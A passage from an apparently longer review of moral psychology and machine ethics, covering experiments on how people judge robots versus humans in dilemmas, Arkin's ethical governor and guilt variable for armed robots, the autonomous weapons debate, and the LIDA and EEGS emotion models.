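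Schein and Gray reply that the moral foundations are varieties of values, much as genres are varieties of music, and not separate mechanisms. They add that experiments on purity tend to use strange acts, such as sex with a corpse, so strangeness may explain part of the results. When they asked people for an example of something morally wrong, more than 90% named a harm such as murder or abuse. This shows that harm comes to mind first, but not that people condemn disloyalty because of harm.

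Defenders and critics of dyadic morality still disagree. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the defenders say they have disconfirmed moral foundations theory using its own definitions and test cases. A critique from the same society grants that reducing morality to harm is parsimonious but questions whether the claims are too good to be true. Gray has not softened his position; Deseret News (2025) reports that his book *Outraged* puts perceived harm at the core of all moral judgments.

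The dispute matters less to a designer than to a psychologist. A component trained only on injuries will fail to recognize betrayal whether the foundations are separate or everything runs through perceived harm, because even in the second case it has never learned that people see betrayal as harmful. It needs examples of betrayal and people's responses to them.

### Refusing free money

The ultimatum game raises a question of fairness with simpler arithmetic than the trolley problem. One player proposes how to divide a sum, say $10, with another. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed amounts. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the proposer offers $1. A responder who cares only about money should accept, because $1 is more than nothing. The utilitarian criterion also favors accepting, since the players then have $10 between them instead of $0.

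Many people refuse low offers anyway. In experiments in industrialized countries, proposers typically offer 40% to 50% of the money, and responders refuse offers below 20% about half the time. Predicting these refusals would help even a machine that only maximizes its own earnings. If half of all responders refuse $2 out of $10, a proposer who offers it earns an average of 0.5 × $8 = $4, whereas an even split, which nearly everyone accepts, earns about $5.

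The evidence that emotion contributes to the refusal is fairly good. In 2003, the neuroscientist Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned 19 people as they responded to offers. Unfair offers produced more activity in the anterior insula, an area associated with disgust and anger, among other things, and people with more activity there refused more of these offers. As with the trolley scans, this does not establish that the feeling caused the refusal. Patients with ventromedial damage refuse more unfair offers but approve of more sacrifices. A designer could not copy this pattern by turning a single "emotion" setting up or down, because anger at an insult and aversion to harming someone have to vary separately.

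Sanfey's participants also refused low offers less often when they believed a computer had made them. The money was the same, so they must have been responding partly to who or what was offering it. A component that learned about unfairness from offers between people would overestimate how much people resent the same offer from a machine.

### When a robot throws the switch

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) made the first such comparison for moral dilemmas in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, which reports two online experiments with 316 people. In their story, either a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" in a coal mine sees a runaway train carrying four miners toward a wall. Switching the train to a side rail will save the four but kill a miner working there.

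In the second experiment, 49% of those who read that the repairman diverted the train called his choice wrong, compared with 15% of those who read that he left it alone. The pattern was reversed for the robot, with 13% calling it wrong to divert the train and 30% calling it wrong to leave it alone. So people seemed to want the robot to save the greater number of lives.

The reversal has not proved reliable. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* reports a follow-up with 199 people, in which Scheutz and Malle changed the story to make clear that hitting the single miner slows the train, so that his death is a means of saving the others. Among people who judged the repairman first, 39% called diverting wrong and 14% called refraining wrong. Among those who judged the robot first, the figures were 33% and 18%, which is not a reliable difference. This may be because people hold robots and humans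 to the same standard when either uses a victim as a means. But the new story also put more emphasis on saving lives, and Scheutz and Malle acknowledge that readers could have understood the miner's death in the original story as a means or not.

Participants then judged the other agent, and their answers shifted. Only 24% of those who had just judged the repairman's diversion called the robot's wrong. Of those who had just judged a robot that did nothing, 35% condemned a repairman who did nothing, up from 14%. The groups were small, but if raters see a human and a machine side by side when providing training data, the comparison itself will probably affect their answers.

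Studies have found more consistent results for blame than for judgments of wrongness. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, report from three further studies that people blame robots more for inaction than for action, but blame humans more for action. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found a weaker version of this pattern in Japan and the United States. One of their experiments used the switch dilemma. In the other, the agent could stop the train by opening a chute, which would drop coal and a worker onto the track. The table gives average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

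| Experiment | Human acts | Human refrains | Robot acts | Robot refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, U.S., switch | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan, switch | 38 | 22 | 36 | 30 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, both countries, chute | 41 | 14 | 42 | 24 |

In all three rows, people blamed both the robot and the human more for acting than for refraining. But they blamed the robot more than the human for refraining. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people excuse a repairman who refrains because they can easily imagine why he would hesitate to kill someone, but find it harder to imagine why a robot would.

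This complicates the case for giving a robot an aversion to harm. The aversion would make the robot refrain from acting more often, and people give a robot less credit than a person for refraining. People understand when a repairman freezes because he cannot bear to kill a man, but nobody has shown that they would accept the same excuse from a robot with an aversion variable.

### Not simply more utilitarian

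*Innocence over utilitarianism*, a series of eight experiments with 3,752 people, suggests that people don't just want machines to save as many lives as possible. The earlier experiments had compared a life-saving action with doing nothing. In this series, the agent had to rescue either one innocent accident victim or the two people who caused the accident. People judged a robot more favorably when it rescued the innocent person, even though that saved fewer lives. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, which discusses the same dilemma, people judged a human lifeguard no more harshly for one choice than for the other.

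*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* also describes research on nursing. People accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force, but not the same decision by a machine with the same consequences. But they accepted both human and machine nurses who disobeyed an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. A general dislike of machine decisions would not produce this pattern, because it should have lowered the ratings of the disobedient machine too.

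Military decisions differ again. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarizes an experiment on a drone strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but endanger a child. People held a human pilot far more responsible for canceling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either decision. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) explain this difference by saying that people less readily see artificial agents as part of social structures. A pilot who cancels is presumably defying a chain of command, and people may not think of a drone as having superiors in the same sense.

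People blamed the human more for acting than for holding back in the mine case, and the reverse in the drone case. In both cases, the machine's choice made less difference to how much people blamed it. That pattern may be the best summary of the blame experiments so far, though it rests on few scenarios. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, which covers the United States, Japan and Germany, describes the wider evidence on blaming artificial agents as mixed and strongly dependent on context.

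### Objecting to the decider

All the experiments described so far asked what people think of a machine's choice, but Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, asked whether a machine should be choosing at all. Participants in their nine studies mostly rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for a given decider to make a life-and-death decision or a parole decision.

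| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery, and the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

People preferred the human even when the machine made the same decision with the same good result. In some studies, the descriptions favored the human by crediting him with compassion and saying the computer had none. But when Bigman and Gray removed those lines from the missile story, the gap was almost as large (2.77 against 1.65).

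Participants also rated how much each decision-maker could think and feel. They gave the parole computer 2.73 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, and the human committee 3.88 and 3.70. These ratings statistically accounted for part of the preference for humans in every study that tested the link, although only the thinking ratings did so in the case of the successful surgery. If people object to machines because machines don't feel, giving a machine emotions might seem an obvious remedy.

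Bigman and Gray played 240 people a recording of a medical computer that either spoke in a flat voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and said it could feel. Participants rated the expressive computer 2.43 for acceptability and the flat one 2.29, which is not a significant difference. Bigman and Gray suspect that some people were more willing to accept a feeling machine while others found it unnerving. The manipulation was also weak, since participants rated even the expressive computer only 1.95 out of 5 for feeling. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would treat a machine they believed could feel, but it does suggest that an emotional voice and a claim to have feelings will not make a machine much more acceptable.

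Competence had a larger effect, but only when people compared the doctor and the computer directly. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of people chose the computer to decide about the surgery. When the computer's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%, 72% chose the computer. But when separate groups each rated only one of them, the higher success rate made no significant difference.

If people object to a machine making the decision at all, flagging particular actions cannot address the objection, because every available action would be flagged. The more natural response is to hand the decision to a person. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the surgery, 4 wanted the computer to decide, 32 wanted the doctor alone, and 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation.

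### Advice from a machine

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) found in four studies with 2,604 people that the problem remains even when a machine only gives advice. In the first study, 1,008 people in Britain read about dilemmas and then saw a recommendation from a human adviser or an AI. Utilitarian advisers appealed to the greater good, while non-utilitarian advisers said that killing is just wrong, even when it has good consequences.

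The participants trusted the AI less than a human who gave the same advice, and said they would blame someone more for following the AI's advice. They also trusted utilitarian advisers, whether human or AI, less than non-utilitarian ones when the victim's death was a means to saving others, as in the crying baby dilemma. When the death was a side effect, they trusted the utilitarian advisers more, but this was because most of them agreed with the advice. After Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement, participants trusted the non-utilitarian advisers more in those dilemmas too.

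The second study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas in which nobody is killed. In one, a woman has planned to spend a week building houses for people in need, but her mother is lonely and housebound after an operation. The utilitarian adviser recommends building the houses because that makes more people happy. Across this dilemma and a similar one about a donation, 67% of participants took the non-utilitarian side and 22% the utilitarian side. A flag that responds only to violence would not trigger here, even though most people disagree with the utilitarian recommendation.

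People were also more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when a human did. After Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement, human advisers lost more trust than AIs did for recommending a sacrificial killing. People seem to make some allowance for a machine that reasons as they expect machines to. Myers and Everett think this could be useful, because an AI could raise options that a human adviser would be reluctant to mention. An AI adviser with a strong built-in aversion to such options would lose that advantage, although it would probably gain some trust overall.

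### A flag fitted to the wrong agent

Most records of human moral judgment concern what people do to each other. Suppose a designer uses such records to build a flag for the mine robot that goes up for any option more than a quarter of people call wrong. With the 2015 figures for the repairman, it flags diverting the train (49%) but not leaving it alone (15%). For the robot, 13% object to diverting and 30% to leaving the train alone, so the flag should do the opposite. In the follow-up, the human data would have given the right answer, since more than a quarter of people objected to diverting and fewer than a quarter to refraining, whichever agent they judged first. The designer could not have known beforehand whether the human data would give the right answer for the robot.

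Dyadic morality offers a partial explanation. People attribute less thought and intention to machines, so a harmful act by a machine should look less like an intentional agent hurting a victim. That fits the small number of people who condemned the robot for diverting the train in the 2015 study. The theory does not explain why people blame a robot more than a human for doing nothing, which suggests they also have expectations about what machines are for.

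It is safer to ask people about machines, preferably the machine in question, and to ask separately whether it should be deciding at all. However, in the American samples that Komatsu and colleagues analyzed, between a quarter and a third of participants rejected the premise that a robot could be a target of moral judgment, some because it lacks moral emotions and others because it only follows its program. The researchers excluded such participants from their main analysis of the chute experiment, so its blame scores describe only people who were willing to judge a robot, although a robot in use would also encounter people who were not.

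People's judgments can also change after they hear from a machine. In interviews for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants complained that an AI lacked the empathy that moral judgment requires. But one participant who had considered an act "categorically wrong" said the AI's reasoning had made the case seem ambiguous. If many people respond this way, a flag fitted to their earlier judgments will gradually become outdated.

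Answers differ between countries, and so can the gap between judgments about humans and machines. In the ultimatum game, the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered about a quarter of the money on average and almost never refused an offer. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* notes that an earlier experiment by Komatsu found that people applied the same norms to robots and humans. In the later chute experiment, 57% of Americans said that a human could permissibly open the chute, and 55% said the same of a robot. Among Japanese participants, 40% would permit a human to open it and 51% would permit a robot. Judgments about the human would therefore have predicted judgments about the robot well in the United States, but in Japan they would have overstated objections to the robot by 11 percentage points.

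## A guilt variable in a military robot: Arkin's ethical adaptor

Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed software to keep an armed robot within the laws of war, a standard they used instead of surveys of what people condemn. They then added a guilt variable for when an approved attack does more damage than the robot expected. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) introduced the variable, and *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes it along with the rest of the system. The US Army Research Office funded the work, and all the tests ran in a simulator.

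### Checking an attack beforehand

The robot's ordinary control software proposes to attack any enemy it has identified. A second program, the ethical governor, sits between that software and the weapons. Its name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. The robot can fire only if four conditions hold:

1. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
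2. No prohibition applies. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are the orders that tell a particular force when it may fire.
3. At least one rule of engagement requires the attack. Permission alone is not enough.
4. Some combination of weapon, aim and firing position keeps the collateral damage in proportion to the military importance of the target. The governor searches for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and their property.

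If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports the prohibition to the operator, and the robot's planning software searches for another way to carry out the mission. The governor weighs harms only if no prohibition applies.

In one test, loosely based on a real event, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it has permission to attack. The control software orders an attack, but the governor blocks it because one prohibition covers any identified target near a cultural landmark, and a cemetery counts as a landmark. Most people would probably approve of the result, but the program reaches it because of the cemetery, not the mourning, so this prohibition would not apply to a funeral in an open field.

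The design also depends on the robot being able to tell fighters from civilians. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gives the example of a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognize her fear and the children's game, but a robot might register one person running toward it and two people with weapons.

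### Adding up guilt afterwards

The ethical adaptor deals with attacks that the governor approved and that turned out badly. After firing, the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground, and compares it with the governor's forecast. Guilt rises when

actual damage − predicted damage > tolerance

The designer sets a tolerance for each type of damage. If the tolerance for civilian casualties is zero, one unexpected casualty is enough to raise the guilt variable. Operators and friendly troops can also raise it by criticizing what the robot did.

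To decide how much guilt to add, Arkin and Ulam adapted a model of human guilt that the psychologists Smits and De Boeck had published in 2003:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(β − θ)

P is the probability that a given person feels guilty in a given situation. β is the situation's power to induce guilt, θ is the person's guilt threshold, and a is a weight attached to the situation. If β equals θ, the person has a 50% chance of feeling guilty. If β is two units above θ and a is 1, the chance is 88%. β is a weighted sum of several components plus a constant, τ.

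The adaptor uses only the right-hand side of this equation and treats it as an amount of guilt:

guilt = a(β − θ)

Smits and De Boeck wanted to predict who feels guilty and when, so their model includes appraisals such as whether the person feels responsible and thinks she has broken a norm. The robot's version changes the model substantially by replacing these appraisals with four measures of damage. The original model has no scale for converting a death into units of guilt, so Arkin and colleagues chose the weights themselves.

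| Component of β | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | infinite |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 |

For the last two components, the weight multiplies the size of the robot's underestimate. The constant τ comes from the operator's input, and θ is a threshold that the designers set for each robot before the mission. The multiplier a now gets smaller as the importance of the mission increases. The adaptor adds each new amount to a running total, which can only rise during the mission unless an operator intervenes.

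### Two strikes by a simulated helicopter

In the published scenario, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two zones and has orders to attack any enemy fighters it identifies there. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. Each type of weapon has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive type has the lowest. When the robot's guilt total passes a threshold, the adaptor switches off that type for the rest of the mission. At the maximum of 100, the robot loses all its weapons.

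The helicopter bombs an enemy unit in the first zone after forecasting no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then discover that the bomb killed two civilians, and the robot detects that it badly damaged a nearby civilian building. The adaptor treats the excess casualties and the excess damage as underestimates of size 1. No friendly troops were hurt and the mission is of medium importance, so a is 0.75:

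guilt = 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

This exceeds the threshold for the bombs, so the helicopter continues with only its missiles and gun. In the second zone it fires a missile and again kills more civilians than predicted. The total reaches 100 and the adaptor switches off all the weapons. The helicopter can still do reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again until people have reviewed the mission or an operator overrides the adaptor and takes responsibility for doing so.

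The published calculation leaves out the threshold θ, which amounts to setting it to zero. With a threshold of 20, the first strike would have produced guilt of only 0.75 × (77 − 20) = 42.75. Harms below the threshold would also add no guilt, however often they happened, because each incident would have to exceed it separately.

Arkin and colleagues say that all the numbers in the scenario are arbitrary and that the prototype is only a proof of concept. The simulation shows that the program follows its formula, but nobody compared the guilt scores with human judgments of the same strikes, so the simulation provides no evidence that the formula measures anything people care about.

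### Less guilt when the mission matters

The scenarios used three values of *a*. These values give very different amounts of guilt for the first strike, which killed two people and ruined a building.

| Importance of the mission | a | Guilt from the first strike |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 |
| High | 0.5 | 38.5 |

If the threshold for bombs were 50, the helicopter would lose access to its bombs on a mission of low or medium importance but keep it on an important one. Military importance also affects guilt twice. An important target raises the amount of civilian harm the robot may cause before any of it counts as excessive, and an important mission then reduces the guilt for any excess.

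The discount has some justification. The laws of war also weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and disarming a robot is a greater military loss when its mission is more important. But the adaptor is meant to stop a robot from repeating an error. A robot that has misjudged the blast of a bomb is just as likely to misjudge the next one on an important mission, and the people nearby are in just as much danger.

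Harm that the robot foresaw adds little or no guilt. Suppose the governor predicts two civilian deaths, finds them proportionate and approves the attack, and exactly two civilians die. If the adaptor adds guilt only when damage exceeds the forecast, it adds nothing. If it counts every civilian casualty, as the weight of 1 suggests, it adds 1.5 on a mission of medium importance. It would then take 77 foreseen deaths to produce as much guilt as the two unforeseen deaths and the damaged building. By contrast, one friendly casualty disarms the robot immediately because its weight is infinite. The numbers are placeholders, but the emphasis on unforeseen harm is deliberate, since Arkin and colleagues intended guilt to result only from unintended effects.

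The adaptor is therefore poor at detecting actions that a calculation permits but people reject. It responds only after somebody has died, and mainly to factual errors in the governor's forecast. If the forecast was accurate, the guilt variable barely changes, even if the attack was appalling.

The adaptor is also cruder than human guilt, which can lead a person to reconsider the act she feels guilty about. It only limits accumulated damage, and it takes away all the bombs whether the damage came from a faulty sensor, an old map or bad luck. The designers planned a review after each mission that could turn the causes of guilt into new prohibitions, which would be closer to learning from a mistake, but they had not built it when they published the full account.

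Such a limit is still useful. Arkin and colleagues point out that errors and uncertainty can only make the robot less destructive, and that a robot able to stop using its weapons after unexpected results is better than one that cannot. Their argument is hard to dispute if an army is going to use the robot anyway.

### Compassion and the laws of war

The robot has a variable for guilt but none for compassion. Arkin and colleagues concede that some people will see this as a serious deficit, and say they found few models of compassion that a programmer could use. But they argue that strict obedience to the laws of war already amounts to compassion for civilians, the wounded and other noncombatants, because lawmakers have "legislated" much of it into those laws. Arkin hoped to add compassion, empathy and remorse to robots that look after children or old people. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated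 by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) returns to moral emotions in a project on robots whose ethical frameworks conflict.

Arkin also thinks robots should be compared with soldiers as they actually behave. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so as those with low levels. Some 17% agreed with treating all noncombatants as insurgents, and fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behavior. Designers can build a robot without anger or fear, and it does not have to shoot first to protect itself.

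These figures are a good reason not to copy every human emotion into a weapon. They do not show how well a robot would behave, and Arkin wrote that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed.

Human Rights Watch accepted in 2018 that a robot's immunity to anger and fear has some advantages, but it objects that a machine without emotions also lacks compassion, which can stop a soldier from killing someone the law allows him to kill. Its 2012 report gives the example of a child pointing a gun. A robot might shoot, perhaps lawfully, while a soldier might think of his own children and try to capture the child or go another way. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues more generally that people instinctively resist killing, and that this resistance protects life beyond what the law requires.

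Both sides cite research on soldiers who did not shoot. Arkin cites US Army interviews from the Second World War in which only 15% of 400 men had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. He uses this finding, which historians have since disputed, to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters. Human Rights Watch cites a retired Army Ranger's research on the same reluctance to shoot, which it regards as one of the best protections civilians have.

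The child with the gun is a weak example for Human Rights Watch. A soldier facing that child has to weigh mercy against his own life, but an army can accept losing a robot. A robot ordered never to fire in its own defense might spare more of these children than frightened soldiers do.

Other critics questioned whether machines must lack compassion. On the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, one critic asked how Human Rights Watch could know this when researchers were already trying to build emotional robots, but conceded that compassion might not be the first thing anyone would design into a weapon. The legal commentator Benjamin Wittes objected to the proposed ban in a post whose title accused the organization of preferring indiscriminate humans to discriminating robots (Wittes 2012, *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans*). His objection has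 force if robots do discriminate better than humans, but it doesn't address killings that are wrong even when the robot correctly distinguishes combatants from civilians.

### The girl with the goats

The best-known example is a case in which soldiers did not carry out such a killing. In a talk on his book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre (2018) described an incident from his time as a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan. Burt (2018), in a review of the book for the group Drone Wars UK, dates it to 2004. Scharre's sniper team was on a mountaintop near the Pakistani border, more exposed than it had hoped, when a girl of about five or six came out of a nearby village with some goats. She walked in a long loop around the soldiers and kept looking at them. They later realized that the chirping they had heard was her radio and that she was reporting their position. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she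 left, and the team had to fight them.

Afterwards the soldiers discussed what to do if something similar happened. They thought they might catch the person and search for a radio. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre says shooting her would have been legal, because the laws of war set no minimum age for a combatant and she was scouting for the enemy. He concludes that a machine programmed to comply with those laws would have killed her.

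The legal point may be less settled than Scharre suggests, since Human Rights Watch notes that experts disagree about what counts as taking a direct part in hostilities. Arkin's governor is also more restrained than the machine Scharre imagines. It approves an attack only if the attack is required as well as not prohibited, so its decision would depend on the rules of engagement for that mission. If they required attacks on enemy scouts, and the robot correctly identified the girl as one, the governor could approve the shot. The compassion written into the laws of war would not protect her, because it mostly covers people who are not fighting, and she would now legally count as fighting.

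The guilt variable would not help either. Suppose the robot kills her with a single accurate shot, as predicted. There are no friendly casualties, no noncombatant casualties and no damaged buildings:

guilt = a × (0 + 0 + 0) = 0

The robot keeps all its weapons. An appalled operator could raise the guilt variable by criticizing the robot, which is the only way human disapproval of a lawful killing can enter the system. But the girl would already be dead, and the robot would lose its weapons only if the criticism raised the variable far enough.

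A commander could add a mission-specific prohibition against firing on children. It would protect the girl, but not a confused old man whom the Taliban had forced to carry a radio. To protect such people without a rule for each of them, the system would need a warning signal that responds, before the robot fires, to what people would find unacceptable. Neither the governor nor the adaptor provides one.

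Scharre's story is limited evidence of human compassion because it concerns one team on one day, and the Surgeon General's figures suggest that not every unit would have behaved as well. It is much better evidence that a machine can obey the law perfectly and still do things that almost everyone would condemn, since even soldiers under threat never considered a killing that the law permitted.

Scharre asks how a designer could get a machine to distinguish what is legal from what is right, and he does not treat the case as proof that no machine could make the right choice. Human Rights Watch goes further and holds that killing by machine would violate human dignity even if the machine never picked a wrong target, because the machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes. A better guilt formula cannot meet that objection. It also would not satisfy most respondents in a survey that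 Arkin helped conduct, who found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take life in open warfare as well as in covert operations.

### The treaty talks

It is unclear whether the US military ever adopted any of Arkin's design. He told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers in his position get little or no feedback after handing in a project, although the Department of Defense was still talking to him.

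International rules are also unsettled. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, ended a review conference in Geneva on November 21, 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the convention works by consensus. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. Such a ban would cover the helicopter in Arkin's scenario whether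 or not it had a guilt variable.

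## Emotional appraisal inside a cognitive architecture: LIDA and EEGS

Arkin and Ulam took their guilt formula from psychology but left out its appraisals. Other designers have tried to program the appraisals themselves, so that a machine reacts to the kind of act as well as to the damage. Many rely on the OCC model, a theory that Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published in 1988.

### Turning an event into a number

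In the OCC model, an agent appraises events against its goals, which produces joy or distress; actions against its standards, which produces appreciation or reproach; and people or objects against its attitudes, which produces liking or disliking. Anger combines distress at an event with reproach for whoever caused it, and remorse is the same combination when the agent itself caused the event.

Suppose a nurse tells a care robot to strap a frightened patient into bed because he keeps trying to get up. The robot has two goals, that the patient should not fall and that he should not be afraid. It also has a standard against holding people down against their will. Before obeying, it appraises the act, using these invented scores between −1 and 1:

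| What strapping him in would do | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a fall | goal | +0.6 |
| Frighten him more | goal | −1.0 |
| Hold him down against his will | standard | −0.64 |

The two goals average −0.2, so the act is slightly undesirable and contributes 0.2 to remorse. The broken standard contributes another 0.64, for a total of 0.84. In the OCC model, an emotion arises only if this total exceeds a threshold, and its strength is the difference between the two. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot registers remorse at a strength of 0.54, and a designer could use that number as a flag.

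The addition here is only one possible choice. Ojha, Vitale and Williams (2020), in *EEGS*, point out that the OCC theory gives no explicit formulas for the appraisals. Two programmers who follow it faithfully can therefore write programs that produce different emotions for the same event.

### One decision cycle in LIDA

In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010) explain how feelings could enter moral decisions in LIDA, a general model of human cognition that Stan Franklin's research group was implementing in software. They wanted to show that an agent can make many moral decisions with the same mechanisms it uses for everything else.

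LIDA follows the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. On this theory, many specialized processes run in the brain at once and compete for attention, and the winner's content goes out to all the others. One cycle of sensing, attending and acting takes about 300 milliseconds. Cycles overlap, so there can be five to ten a second. If the care robot ran on LIDA, a cycle would go roughly like this:

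1. The robot's sensors take in the scene, and its perceptual memory recognizes a bed, some straps and a frightened face. Links connect these percepts to positive or negative feelings.
2. The percepts call up remembered events, such as an earlier patient who struggled. The software combines percepts and memories into a model of the current situation.
3. Small programs called attention codelets search this model for whatever their designers built them to notice, and group what they find into coalitions. One coalition might contain the frightened face and the straps, and another the nurse's order and the risk of a fall.
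4. The coalitions compete, and the system broadcasts the contents of the winner.
5. Procedural memory offers actions that suit the broadcast, and the robot selects one and carries it out.

The links between percepts and feelings are the main way a LIDA agent holds values. They also affect what the agent attends to. If the frightened face is linked to a strong negative feeling, it has a better chance of reaching the broadcast, and the robot is more likely to take it into account.

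### Proposals and objections

A familiar situation takes a single cycle, while an unfamiliar one takes many. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, model this longer deliberation on William James's account of the will, in which ideas propose an action, object to it or support it. The proposal to strap the patient in wins attention first. In a later cycle, a rule against restraining people wins attention as an objection. An exception for patients in danger might then come up in support of the proposal.

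In LIDA, proposals and objections both lose strength with each cycle, so a strong proposal outlasts a weak objection. But a constraint such as the one against killing can have strong links to shame or fear, which keep its activation high and make it hard to override. A strong enough feeling can bring the objection close to a veto.

Its influence also depends on a timer. Deliberation ends when no objection remains or when the timer runs out, so time pressure can force a decision while objections still stand. This is sensible if a patient is already climbing over the bed rail, but less so if someone set the timer mainly to suit a busy ward.

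Habit is another risk, because an agent can learn to produce a response in a single cycle once that response has repeatedly met no objection. A robot that has strapped in dozens of patients without objection might stop deliberating about whether to do so. Wallach and colleagues accept that LIDA agents, which have no fixed moral rules at their core, can act on strong impulses without necessarily considering other people's needs, but they expect moral sensitivity to come with experience. After each decision, another codelet directs attention to any gap between the expected and actual results, and the agent learns from it.

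None of this tests LIDA's moral competence, which Wallach and colleagues say nobody can judge without building a full LIDA. LIDA's predecessor, IDA, was a working program that found new postings for US sailors. By 2010 some parts of LIDA were running, but others existed only as designs. The mechanism for learning what to attend to and the codelets that would detect morally relevant facts still had to be designed.

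### From elicitation to regulation in EEGS

EEGS, the Ethical Emotion Generation System, is a smaller program, and its designers at the University of Technology Sydney did implement it. It generates ten emotions for social robots, including anger, reproach and feeling sorry for someone, but not guilt, shame or remorse. Because it could not reproduce the care robot's remorse, the example here changes so that the robot watches the nurse strap the patient in herself.

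The elicitation module supplies a first reaction, a number from −1 to 1 for how good or bad the action is. In one set of examples, greeting someone scores 0.31 and kicking someone scores −0.74. Ojha and colleagues got these numbers by asking people to rate each action in its context, then gave EEGS the averages.

The appraisal module compares that number with the robot's goals, standards and attitudes. Desirability is the average effect on all the robot's goals. When the action's score and the goal's score have opposite signs, the effect on that goal is

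effect = (difference in size between the two scores ÷ the goal's depth in the goal hierarchy) − 1

This formula can rate a milder harm as more undesirable than a severe one, which is almost certainly not what the designers wanted. For a goal with a score of 0.3, two levels down, an action that scores −0.3 has an effect of 0 ÷ 2 − 1 = −1, the worst possible. An action that scores −1, the lowest possible score, has an effect of only 0.7 ÷ 2 − 1 = −0.65.

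The affect generation module then turns the appraisals into emotions. For anger, it adds the contribution from undesirability to a contribution from blame, and surprise increases the blame:

anger = undesirability + blame^(1 − unexpectedness)

With the earlier figures of 0.2 and 0.64, a restraint that the robot fully expected produces anger of 0.84. If unexpectedness is 0.5, the blame term rises from 0.64 to 0.8 and anger reaches 1. This effect of surprise is plausible as psychology, but it makes anger less suitable as a moral warning, because the robot would react least on a ward where the staff strap patients down every night. The module also adjusts each emotion by a tenth of the robot's current mood, so earlier unpleasant events unrelated to the patient would make it slightly angrier with the nurse.

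### Ethics in charge of emotion

The last module, regulation, reverses the usual direction of influence. In Arkin's robot and in LIDA, an emotion-like signal acts on the choice of action. In EEGS, ethical reasoning acts on the emotion. Several emotions may be active at once, and the module selects the one that is most acceptable to express. Each gets the score

score = average approval of showing this emotion to this person × strength of the emotion

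Suppose the robot's memory holds three standards about anger at the nurse. The robot should not show it (−0.8), one colleague may (+0.25), and another should not (−0.5). The average is −0.35, so anger at full strength (1.0) scores −0.35. If the robot's standards rate showing distress to her at 0.5 and its distress has a strength of 0.2, distress scores 0.1. The robot therefore expresses distress, although its anger is five times as strong.

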